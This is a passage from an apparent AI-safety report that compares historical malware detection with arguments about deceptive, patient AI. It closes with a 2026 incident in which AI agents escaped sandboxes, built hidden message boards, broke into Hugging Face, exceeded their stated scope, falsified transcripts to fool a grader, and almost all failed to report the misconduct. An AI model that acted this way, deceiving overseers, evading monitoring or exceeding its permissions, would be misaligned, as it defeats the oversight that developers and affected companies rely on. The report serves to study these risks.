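The bias also affects the first premise, since c is the share of attempts that fail through their own errors. The second premise depends more on p, and the record is no better a guide to p, because unnoticed blunders go unrecorded just as unnoticed successes do. Stoll's printouts are useful because they include attempts that the targets missed. Anyone who checked could have seen the intruder's failed logins, but very few sites reported them.

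### Spreading makes hiding harder

Defenders of the premise can reply that the early record consists mostly of viruses and worms, and that code that spreads widely is hard to hide. Stoll's figures show why. If each target has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting an attack, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten targets and about 99% with 450. This assumes that targets notice attacks independently, which is only roughly true, but the difference is large enough to remain even if these estimates are quite inaccurate.

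Stuxnet comes close to a test of whether malware that spreads more widely is found sooner, because its early version spread by one narrow route and its later versions by many. Researchers found the later versions first, within about a year of the first of those appearing. The versions differed in other ways too, and crashes on infected machines may have mattered more to the discovery than the number of machines, but wider spread created more chances for a crash. fast16's developers seem to have understood the risk of spreading widely, since the program checked that the next machine was on the same local network before copying itself.

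The worms and viruses of the 1980s probably had a high chance of being noticed, and few widespread ones probably escaped notice altogether. We can't assume the same about malware from attackers who want something from one particular place, because they have no reason to spread it.

### Whether beginners could hide

States probably built the programs with the longest lags in the table, and states are not beginners. Symantec's researchers told Zetter that fast16 required massive expertise, including knowledge of how engineers simulate a bomb. SentinelOne contrasts it with other network worms of the early 2000s, which were mostly written by enthusiasts, spread fast and did little. If the first misaligned AI systems resemble the enthusiasts, long-hidden state programs are a poor guide to how those systems will behave.

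This reply is only partly right. Stoll describes the Berkeley intruder as patient and plodding, not brilliant at finding new flaws, yet the intruder went unnoticed at most of the places he entered because hardly anyone was looking. The Alvi brothers were not a state either.

The reply also depends on what counts as a new threat class. Stuxnet and fast16 are late, sophisticated members of the class of self-copying programs. But SentinelOne calls fast16 the first operation of its kind, meaning covert software sabotage of high-precision calculations. If that is the class, its earliest known member stayed hidden for well over a decade. Anyone who expects early misaligned AI to be clumsy has to explain why it belongs with the hobbyists' worms rather than with a new kind of attack by capable people.

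### What the 1980s may still conceal

If the 1980s had produced many hidden programs, some should have surfaced by now. The late discoveries in the table date from the 2000s, and none has revealed many hidden viruses from twenty years earlier. If each hidden program had a 5% chance of being found each year, people would have found about 87% of them after 40 years (1 − 0.95^40).

But the yearly chance of discovery was probably much lower, and it must have fallen over time. Researchers found Stuxnet 0.5 and fast16 because copies had reached online collections of suspicious files, which they could search years later. No such collections existed in the 1980s, and most of that decade's floppy disks and machines are gone. At a 1% yearly chance, people would have found only a third of the hidden programs by now. So the absence of late discoveries is some evidence against there having been many hidden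 programs, but it is weaker than it first appears.

For intrusions, the evidence points the other way. When Stoll's team put printers on the laboratory's incoming lines to watch one man, they also recorded several unrelated break-in attempts. The laboratory was an ordinary research institute, and it found more than it had expected as soon as it started looking, so other networks of the time probably had similar attempts that nobody recorded.

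### How much of the second premise survives

The second premise holds up well for programs that copy themselves widely, even if half of them were well hidden. With the illustrative figures above, each program has a 45% chance of being both clumsy and discovered, so the chance of at least one such case among ten independent programs is over 99%. If only a tenth of attackers are clumsy, that chance drops to about 61%. Defenders would then quite possibly get a warning, but they would be wrong to treat the attackers they caught as typical.

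The premise holds up badly for attacks on a few chosen targets, especially the assumption that people will trace the effects to malware. The inspectors at Natanz saw broken centrifuges, and the engineers whom fast16 deceived probably saw strange results, but neither group knew it was seeing an attack.

Misaligned AI could resemble either kind of malware. An agent that copies itself across the internet would be as likely to be noticed as a worm. An agent that quietly falsifies its developer's safety tests, which is the main concern of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, would be much more like fast16. That malware corrupted its victims' tests of a design, which made them distrust the design. The malware record gives little reason to expect that people would notice such an agent early.

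## Arguments that misaligned AI will, or will not, act too early

Early malware authors had little reason to wait. If a virus failed, its author could write another, and Robert Morris risked a criminal trial at worst. A misaligned AI would have more to lose, because a developer who discovered its aims could retrain it until it no longer had them. The main theoretical dispute about the first premise is whether this risk would make such an AI wait until it could win.

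### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in a 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the AI's behaviour might even improve as it got smarter, right up to the point where it turned on its overseers. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. The AI has long-term aims that its developers would reject.
2. It understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they learned of those aims.
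3. While it is weak, good behaviour therefore serves its aims better than an attack would.
4. Above some level of ability, it can take what it wants and resist a shutdown, so it no longer needs to behave well.
5. It can tell whether it has reached that level.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons for the third step. A weak agent gains more from trade and cooperation than from fighting, so it may seem to care about others' interests. Seeming to care also gives programmers less reason to shut it down or change its goals. Both reasons disappear once the agent is strong enough.

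If Bostrom is right, good test results are weak evidence that an AI is safe, because an AI with good aims and a patient AI with bad aims would both pass. Developers who watched each new version behave better than the last in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, would reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer, but they could be wrong. The good behaviour of a present-day model, which Bostrom predicted, therefore isn't evidence for or against his view.

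The fifth step is the most doubtful. It requires the AI to be good at judging its own chances, which is a separate skill from doing harm or hiding its intentions. Even if all three skills improve gradually, the first serious attempt could succeed, provided that concealment and self-assessment develop early enough. Sailors planning a mutiny, for example, keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown slowly for months. But if the ability to do harm develops first, we should expect some failed attempts.

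### The sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. He compared faking to maintaining a web of lies, which quickly gets complicated. Other writers developed his objection into the sordid stumble, in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it is able to hide them. This argument also has several steps:

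1. A new AI knows little about human values or about the people overseeing it, and learns about both gradually.
2. Deceiving those people takes more skill than the AI has when it first tries.
3. The overseers are checking its behaviour during this period.
4. So the AI either doesn't try to lie, or lies badly and gets caught.

The reasoning behind the second step is that only a tiny fraction of the things an AI might say or do would deceive anyone, so an AI would have to be extraordinarily capable to find one at its first attempt.

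If having good values is easier than faking them, as Goertzel claims, the most likely result is an AI that has good values and so has nothing to reveal. Predicting the stumble requires also assuming that some AIs fail to acquire good values and are bad at faking them.

It is also unclear that faking is much harder than being sincere. An AI that sincerely wants to please its overseers has to predict what they will approve of. A deceptive AI has to make the same predictions and also decide when to stop acting on them. While it is weak, it may rarely need to lie, because cooperating is its best policy anyway. This answers much of Goertzel's objection, but it answers less if overseers question the AI about its aims or read its written reasoning, because the AI then has to keep a false account consistent across thousands of conversations, as Goertzel imagined.

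The LessWrong entry *Treacherous Turn* says the outcome depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and whether reliable abilities or reliable values are easier to train. It notes that many tasks reward an AI for becoming more capable, while relatively few reward it for having exactly a human's goals. That favours the treacherous turn, because the ability to deceive may improve as a side effect of training on ordinary work.

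### Manipulation without a first lie

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, and a co-author made a different criticism of the argument for the stumble, which assumes that an AI will start to lie while it is still bad at lying. They described an AI that never does this.

In their example, a company promises to show people only unbiased news. It trains an AI to choose stories and rewards it whenever readers label a story "unbiased". The readers have their own biases, so from the first day the AI is learning to make stories look unbiased to them. If the company rewards it for the labels it collects over a month, the AI finds by trial and error that some readers are easy to influence. For instance, when it shows them one blatantly slanted story among twenty others, they label the other twenty unbiased. It then finds that certain stories change what readers believe, and learns to move whole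 groups of readers towards beliefs that make them easy to please. Eventually it has a method for getting the label from nearly every reader.

The AI doesn't need to think about deception at any point in this process, so there is no clumsy first lie for anyone to notice. Armstrong and his co-author gave a similar example for hidden abilities. In their example, readers get angry when they discover that a machine wrote their news, so the machine learns to write in a more obviously artificial way. It in effect hides how well it can write, without planning to.

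One reply is that developers could put the news AI in a simulated world, with simulated readers whose beliefs they can measure, and see whether it manipulates the readers. An AI that manipulates people without knowing it has no reason to behave differently in a test. If the AI holds back because it suspects a test, it is already hiding its behaviour deliberately, as in the treacherous turn.

This reply seems right, but it depends on developers thinking of the test. Without that test, the news AI would produce no visible failure, much as fast16 gave its victims wrong results that they apparently blamed on their software. Armstrong's example therefore casts more doubt on whether people would notice an early failure than on whether one would occur.

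### The most overconfident AI acts first

In 2024, the pseudonymous blogger titotal made a different case for early failures. It allows for AIs that are good at lying and patient on average, as long as they don't all agree about when to attack. titotal called it the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a video game player who charges into a fight while his team is still planning it.

Suppose that 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to take over the world. Each needs ten years of preparation to have an 80% chance of winning, but doesn't know this, so it estimates the time needed, prepares for that long and then attacks. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, so it barely matters that the estimates are right on average.

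We can calculate when that happens. Let m(n) be the number of standard deviations by which the lowest of n independent estimates falls below the average, if the estimates follow a normal distribution. On average, m is about 0.85 for three estimates, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000. Then:

expected first attack = mean − standard deviation × m(n)

For 1,000 AIs this gives 10 − 2 × 3.24, or about 3.5 years. For ten AIs it gives 6.9 years, and for three it gives 8.3 years. In titotal's simulations of 1,000 AIs, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years. This is consistent with an average of 3.5 years, because occasional very early attacks pull the average below the most common value.

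The first attack comes on time only if every AI estimates ten years or more. The chance of that is one in eight with three independent AIs and practically zero with 1,000.

Larger errors would make the first attack even earlier. If the AIs were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the most overconfident of 1,000 would act after about one year. titotal thought errors this large were plausible, because working out how to defeat humanity involves many unknowns that an AI could resolve only through experiments that might expose it.

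The simple model assumes that an AI makes one estimate and keeps to it. A real AI could check its progress in the third year, see that it was far from ready and wait longer. It could also add a safety margin. If each of 1,000 independent AIs waited 6.5 years longer than its own estimate, the first attack would come in year ten on average. titotal replies that only one AI has to skip these precautions. That is a fair reply, but it relies heavily on the AIs differing from one another.

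### Copies of one model share their errors

The calculation treats the 1,000 estimates as independent. Like the fifty attempts in the earlier example, estimates by copies of one model probably aren't.

To allow for this, we can split each AI's error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own. If ρ is the correlation between any two AIs' errors, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. It makes every AI early or late together, so it doesn't spread them out. Only the individual part does, and its standard deviation is the original one times √(1 − ρ). The formula becomes:

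expected first attack = mean − standard deviation × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

With a correlation of 0.9 among 1,000 AIs, the expected time until the first attack is 10 − 2 × 0.316 × 3.24, or about 8 years instead of 3.5. The table shows the expected time for other values.

| Number of AIs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
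| 1,000 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.4 |

When the correlation between the AIs' errors is 0.9, a thousand AIs give about as much early warning as four independent ones. The chance that the first attack comes in year ten or later also rises to about one in seven, because the shared error may make all the AIs too cautious at once.

Nobody knows the real correlation, and it may differ between pairs of AIs. Suppose five developers each run 200 copies of their own model, with a correlation of 0.9 between copies of the same model and none between different developers' models. The expected first attack then moves back to about year six. Adding a developer with a truly different model gives much more warning than adding another hundred copies of an existing model.

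Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* gives reasons to expect AIs to be similar. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies. Other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Those that compete will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use existing models to help build new ones, which may pass on the existing models' values.

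Hubinger concluded that a warning about deceptive AI was unlikely, because similar AIs could coordinate to turn on people at the same time. Critics replied that organisations adapt models to different tasks with different data, which could give the models different aims. Hubinger thought that adapting a general model mostly directs it to a task without changing its ultimate aim. Critics also pointed out that humans are very similar and still often fail to coordinate.

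Coordination would help the AIs less if their errors were correlated. If 1,000 AIs with independent errors pooled their estimates, the average would typically be wrong by only about 0.06 years. With a correlation of 0.9, the typical error would be 1.9 years, almost as large as a single AI's, because they would all repeat the same mistake. A group of copies that acted on this pooled estimate would still attack more than two years too early about 15% of the time. Shared training therefore makes early attempts rarer, but an attempt that does come too early may involve every copy at once, which would make the failure very visible and possibly very destructive.

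### Fast progress and the threat of replacement

titotal also simulated AIs that appear one after another over five years. The preparation they needed fell from ten years for the first to one year for the last, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. The early, less capable AIs had a head start, and some of them made wild guesses.

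The later AIs won when titotal instead spread the releases over fifty years and assumed that the first AI needed 100 years of preparation, with a standard deviation of ten years in its estimate. The last AI still needed only one year, so it was ready in year 51. To attack before then, the first AI would have had to underestimate its preparation time by 49 years, or nearly five standard deviations. When titotal lowered the first AI's requirement to 70 years, an underestimate of 19 years, or 1.9 standard deviations, was enough, and the first attack was again premature.

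Fast progress removes the warning if a capable AI can arrive and prepare before an earlier one makes a large enough mistake to provide it. In the extreme case, an AI improves itself from harmless to unstoppable within days. titotal considered that very unlikely, and added that AIs too weak to improve themselves this way might still attack and fail first.

These simulations let every AI continue until it attacks, but developers regularly replace their models. A model that expects this has a reason to act early. Suppose it would succeed with probability p if it acted today and q if it waited until it was ready. Let k be the chance that it is still running by then, and s the chance that, if it isn't, a successor with the same aims has taken its place. Then:

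chance of success from waiting = (k + (1 − k) × s) × q

If q is 80%, k is 5% and no successor would share the model's aims, waiting gives it a 4% chance of success. If it thought acting today had a 5% chance, it would do better to act, even knowing it would probably fail. As defined earlier, that failure would come more from weakness than from clumsiness, but it could provide the same warning.

If there is a 50% chance that a successor shares a model's aims, waiting is worth 42%, and it makes no sense for the model to act now with a 5% chance of success. Similar training therefore encourages patience, both because copies make similar estimates and because leaving the job to a successor is safer. A model might also try to influence its successor's training, which would be much harder to notice than an attack.

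The calculation ignores what a model would get if it never rebelled. A model that gets much of what it wants under human control would need better odds before it risked a failed attack. But an AI with only short-term aims may have nothing to gain from waiting. If it wants something within the next hour, a plan that takes a year is useless to it, however likely the plan is to work.

### Whether a weaker AI's disaster would count

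Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, also argue against relying on warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that lets people switch it off at the last moment. Any survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people could draw a different lesson from it.

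One example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

The first part of this argument is nearly true by definition, since an AI that fails clumsily isn't the kind Yudkowsky and Soares mean. It doesn't show that weaker misaligned AIs will hide successfully, and they don't claim that it does. They answer the question in their title with "maybe". Their stronger point, about the third premise, is that a weaker AI's failure may not convince anyone that a stronger one is dangerous. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't necessarily destroy a tenth of the planet. AIs may not do anything clearly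 alarming while they are still weak enough to be safe.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020) that few AIs would be capable of a frightening failure. Such an AI would have to be smart enough to do serious damage but not smart enough to take over, a range he thought was very narrow. AIs in that range would probably realise they couldn't yet take over, and wait. He gave about a 5% chance that an AI would make a real attempt at escape and conquest despite knowing it would almost certainly fail.

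The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a reply on the forum, asking whether Kokotajlo's claim was true of humans. Many people can do frightening harm and almost none could take over a country, so the range between the two is wide for humans. Christiano expected many AI systems to fail in ways that looked malicious and then try to cover it up. For example, AI employees would embezzle money and AI assistants would threaten their users. Such failures would remain rare but cause occasional scandals, and most people would see there was a serious problem.

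Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning. Kokotajlo had asked for a single event that would change the minds of more than half of the people who dismissed the danger at the time. He accepted that a series of smaller events could have the same effect, and that this was more likely. This report's definition of a warning shot doesn't require it to persuade anyone, so many of Christiano's examples would qualify if they revealed the larger danger.

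Christiano also gave the strongest argument against expecting a timely warning. He thought it unlikely, perhaps 10–20%, that all misaligned AIs would want to take over, so that the only frightening thing people could see would be a failed takeover. He thought it more likely that developers would gradually get rid of other failures until only the patient, treacherous systems remained. People would then have seen plenty of AI misbehaviour, but perhaps none from the systems that were waiting to act. Whether the earlier cases had helped would depend on how willing people were to generalise from them.

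Christiano's position seems the most plausible of these. AIs with small or short-term aims have little reason to wait, so some will act early and fail even if every AI planning a takeover is patient. This supports the first premise for misaligned AI in general, but not for the AIs that would do the most damage, which may be as patient as the Berkeley intruder.

### What would separate the views

A steady fall in bad behaviour from one model to the next wouldn't settle the dispute. Goertzel could say that the models were learning human values, Bostrom that they were learning to wait, and Christiano that developers were removing the failures they could see.

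A better test is how well models judge their own chances of success. Researchers can ask a model how likely it is to complete a difficult task, or to deceive a particular checker, and then let it try. If models' estimates become accurate well before the models can do serious harm, the fifth step of the treacherous turn becomes more believable, but if even highly capable models remain badly overconfident, titotal's early attacker becomes more believable.

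The same kind of experiment could measure the correlation in the corrected formula. Researchers would give many copies of a model different tasks and information, ask them all the same forecasting questions, and see whether they erred in the same direction. They would then compare models from different developers. The correlation measured on ordinary tasks might not hold for forecasts about an attack, but it would be better than an invented figure of 0.9.

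Testers can also create false opportunities, in which a model has reason to believe it could get away with misbehaving. If it misbehaves only when success looks likely, that is evidence for a treacherous turn, but if it also misbehaves when success looks unlikely, we should expect more early failures. However, a capable model may recognise the test, so a good result is least reassuring for the models that are best at recognising tests.

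Finally, researchers could study the first lies that models tell about their aims. The sordid stumble predicts a period of unconvincing lies before convincing ones appear, while the treacherous turn allows the first serious lie to be convincing. But unconvincing lies, like clumsy malware, are easier to find, so the known lies would seem to support the sordid stumble even if many convincing ones had gone unnoticed. To reduce this bias, researchers could train models to have a hidden aim that the researchers know, question the models about it, and count both the lies that overseers caught and those they missed.

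## What AI agents did in 2026, judged by the same test

Several AI agents broke out of their limits in 2026, and the unusually detailed records of what they did allow a first check of the four premises against AI itself. An assessment from shortly before these incidents is a useful starting point because it estimated what such agents could do and how well they could hide it.

### What METR expected in the spring

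METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

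METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

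The agents completed software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an adversary would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These agents resemble the ones Christiano expected, which would have short-term aims and little reason to wait.

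METR admits that any company could have left the exercise silently, and that METR left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. The estimate also applied only for a short time, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The condition about an active investigation mattered most, because METR's limit applies to a company that is looking for the problem, and OpenAI mostly wasn't looking for it in the summer of 2026.

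### From a missing file to an outage

OpenAI trained and tested its models in sandboxes. It intended most of the agents to work alone, but they installed software from a shared package server called Artifactory. OpenAI traces the events in its technical report to ordinary training tasks that were impossible as set. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and accidentally left a file there.

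On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own, so the server became an improvised message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't need to break in. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. At about that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

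On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The next day, still during the test, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network and raised the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to act on.

The agents' traffic grew until the server failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. Over that day and the next, they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator rights and built a replacement. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed, although the internal team had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier. Security tests resumed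 on 7 July.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The fixes worked for about two days. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents found a different route through it to the outside internet at 00:06 on 8 July. Later that day they rebuilt the message board by writing messages into the names of folders. Most of these messages came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use.

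*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of what the agents wanted. An agent that had correctly concluded its task was impossible started the main board by asking for ideas. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful attack, for any task in the test. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

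On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private information. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands there. OpenAI reports that the agents then went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

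The attack shrank before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face found the intrusion by using a language model to sort through security signals and pick out related ones. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It did not suggest that a developer's own test had run out of control.

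OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected unusual use of the package server's credentials. By then agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal systems and were taking over a research cluster. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones.

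### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. They couldn't read it all, so they had AI agents do most of the searching and checked samples by hand.

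About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack began, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it, usually soon after they first saw the board. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same research model. We should expect such a high rate of joining if copies share their tendencies, but the agents also read one another's messages and persuaded one another, so their decisions weren't independent even without shared tendencies.

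Stealing the answers, the usual explanation for the intrusion, was only part of the agents' aim. Schneier quotes Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions and interpreted the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' attempts. For about 60 of them, the main motive was getting information about the grader. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

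Some agents also risked ruining their own task to find out something useful to the others. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer copy with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This is a small, real example of an agent leaving unfinished work to a successor, which counted as a reason for patience in the earlier calculation. In this case, though, both agents were trying to cheat as soon as they could.

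Many agents tried to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool outputs that an agent had altered. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. When agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, the reason was always to fool the automated grader, not people.

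OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors read. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contained altered outputs, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

### How far to trust the inquiry

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model themselves.

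GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the searching. Wijk and colleagues found that it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They add in their full report that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports stronger criticism. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, wanted dozens of investigators who had no ties to the company and could take as much time as they needed.

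These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a nearly complete copy of the board, and the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The finding that agents rarely tried to fool people is weaker, because it relies on an AI reader to spot deception, and the reader would miss deception that succeeded. The 7% figure is a minimum, as is the number of known viruses from the 1980s, because both include only detected cases.

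### Whether it was a clumsy failure

The attack was skilled. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and in Hugging Face's systems, and combined them faster than the defenders reacted. They also made many mistakes. Agents overwrote each other's work, impersonated each other by accident and crashed their own runs. One volunteered for an experiment that might destroy its environment and promised to report back, but sent no further messages. Like most of the Morris worm's errors, these mistakes set the agents back but didn't alert anyone.

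The agents were exposed because they generated a lot of activity and did little to hide it. They often worked around automated checks that blocked their next step, but rarely considered what a person might notice. For example, they used a public Hugging Face dataset to send commands to machines they had taken over. Their clearest attempts to mislead people were minor, such as describing a malicious change to a private code repository as temporary network diagnostics.

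If the same agents had worked quietly, OpenAI's server would probably have stayed up in July and Hugging Face would have had fewer signals to connect. The intrusion would have lasted longer, so in this respect the actual intrusion was clumsy.

It fits the rest of the definition less well, because the agents' own errors were not the main reason the harm stayed limited. They had enough access to do much more damage, but their goals did not require it. One agent noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and did neither because of the ethical risk. This restraint is closer to harmlessness than to clumsiness. The sudden loss of so many agents on 12 July also limited the harm, and as far as anyone knows, neither their mistakes nor the defenders' work caused it.

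The agents' biggest error, believing that OpenAI's grader checked how they had obtained the flag, made the harm worse. The grader never checked this, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already generated. Without this error, most of them would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Similarly, the error that exposed the Morris worm also caused nearly all the damage.

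People recognised the problem slowly. OpenAI's tests went on for 54 days after the internal team's observation in late May and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. By comparison, people found the Morris worm within about four hours and knew its author within three days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. The second premise, that people see a failure and trace it to its cause, held only after the agents had broken into another company. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

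METR's spring assessment holds up fairly well. The agents were good at engineering and poor at stealth, and OpenAI traced their activity within about a day once it investigated seriously. But that weakness gave no protection during the weeks when nobody was investigating. The Berkeley intruder of 1986, who was far more careful, also benefited from a lack of investigation.

### The outage of July 2026 and the overload of 1988

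OpenAI's package server failed on 4 July in much the same way as the machines that the Morris worm infected. Neither Morris nor the agents meant to overload anything. In both cases, activity that would have been tolerable in small amounts built up until it disabled systems that people relied on, and they noticed the outage before they noticed the intruder.

The board that agents built after the outage shows how they could produce so much traffic. Agents had to fit messages into folder names, so they shared a file by cutting it into pieces and creating a folder for each one. More than a million of the 1.2 million entries in the investigators' copy were pieces of about 5,900 files, or roughly 180 entries per file. The board from before the outage worked differently, so these figures indicate only the kind of load involved.

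The 1988 overload was much more informative than the July outage to the people who saw it, because it hit many sites at once. The July outage affected one company's internal server. Its responders found a real break-in and a real flaw, which gave them a satisfying explanation, and they could fix the flaw without asking why so many agents had been using the server. They understood more than Chesnais did when he killed the worm's processes at MIT and went out to dinner, but like him, they went back to normal work too early.

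The Morris worm had a fixed set of methods, so blocking them stopped it for good. But the agents were still trying to solve impossible tasks after the repair, and they looked for another way out.

The noise may not last, even if no agent tries to hide. On 10 July, an agent found that the board's main list had become too long to use conveniently, so it created a separate inbox and asked others to reply there. Other agents later copied the idea. They were making the board easier to use, but the same kind of change could also keep a server from failing. Morris would have had to foresee the overload to prevent it, whereas these agents were already dealing with the effects of overload as they worked.

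### A test with the safeguards off

OpenAI argues that the incident is weak evidence about the AI systems its customers use. It ran the test with some safeguards turned off and without the instructions and automatic reviews that its products use. It calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The tasks clearly mattered, because the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions from its ChatGPT product, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

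The containment in July 2026 was too weak to stop the agents, and people who test dangerous systems should build stronger containment. But weak containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to leave.

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence on that point. Their instructions limited them to attacking the specified target through the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were exceeding these limits, and found that the agents often said so. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

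A few agents refused. One saw what was happening on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." In another case, an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the plan after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. These agents were under the same reduced safeguards as the rest, so the test conditions allowed the attack but didn't force agents to join it. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did.

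The earlier test for a narrow explanation was whether the behaviour recurs without the special condition. By that test, it is too narrow to attribute the incident to a security test with its safeguards off, because the first notes on the package server came from agents that were working on spreadsheets and protein data and had no instructions to attack anything. Part of OpenAI's argument still holds, because those agents were also in a research environment without OpenAI's product safeguards. The incident is therefore good evidence about what such models do inside an AI company, but weaker evidence about what they do for customers.

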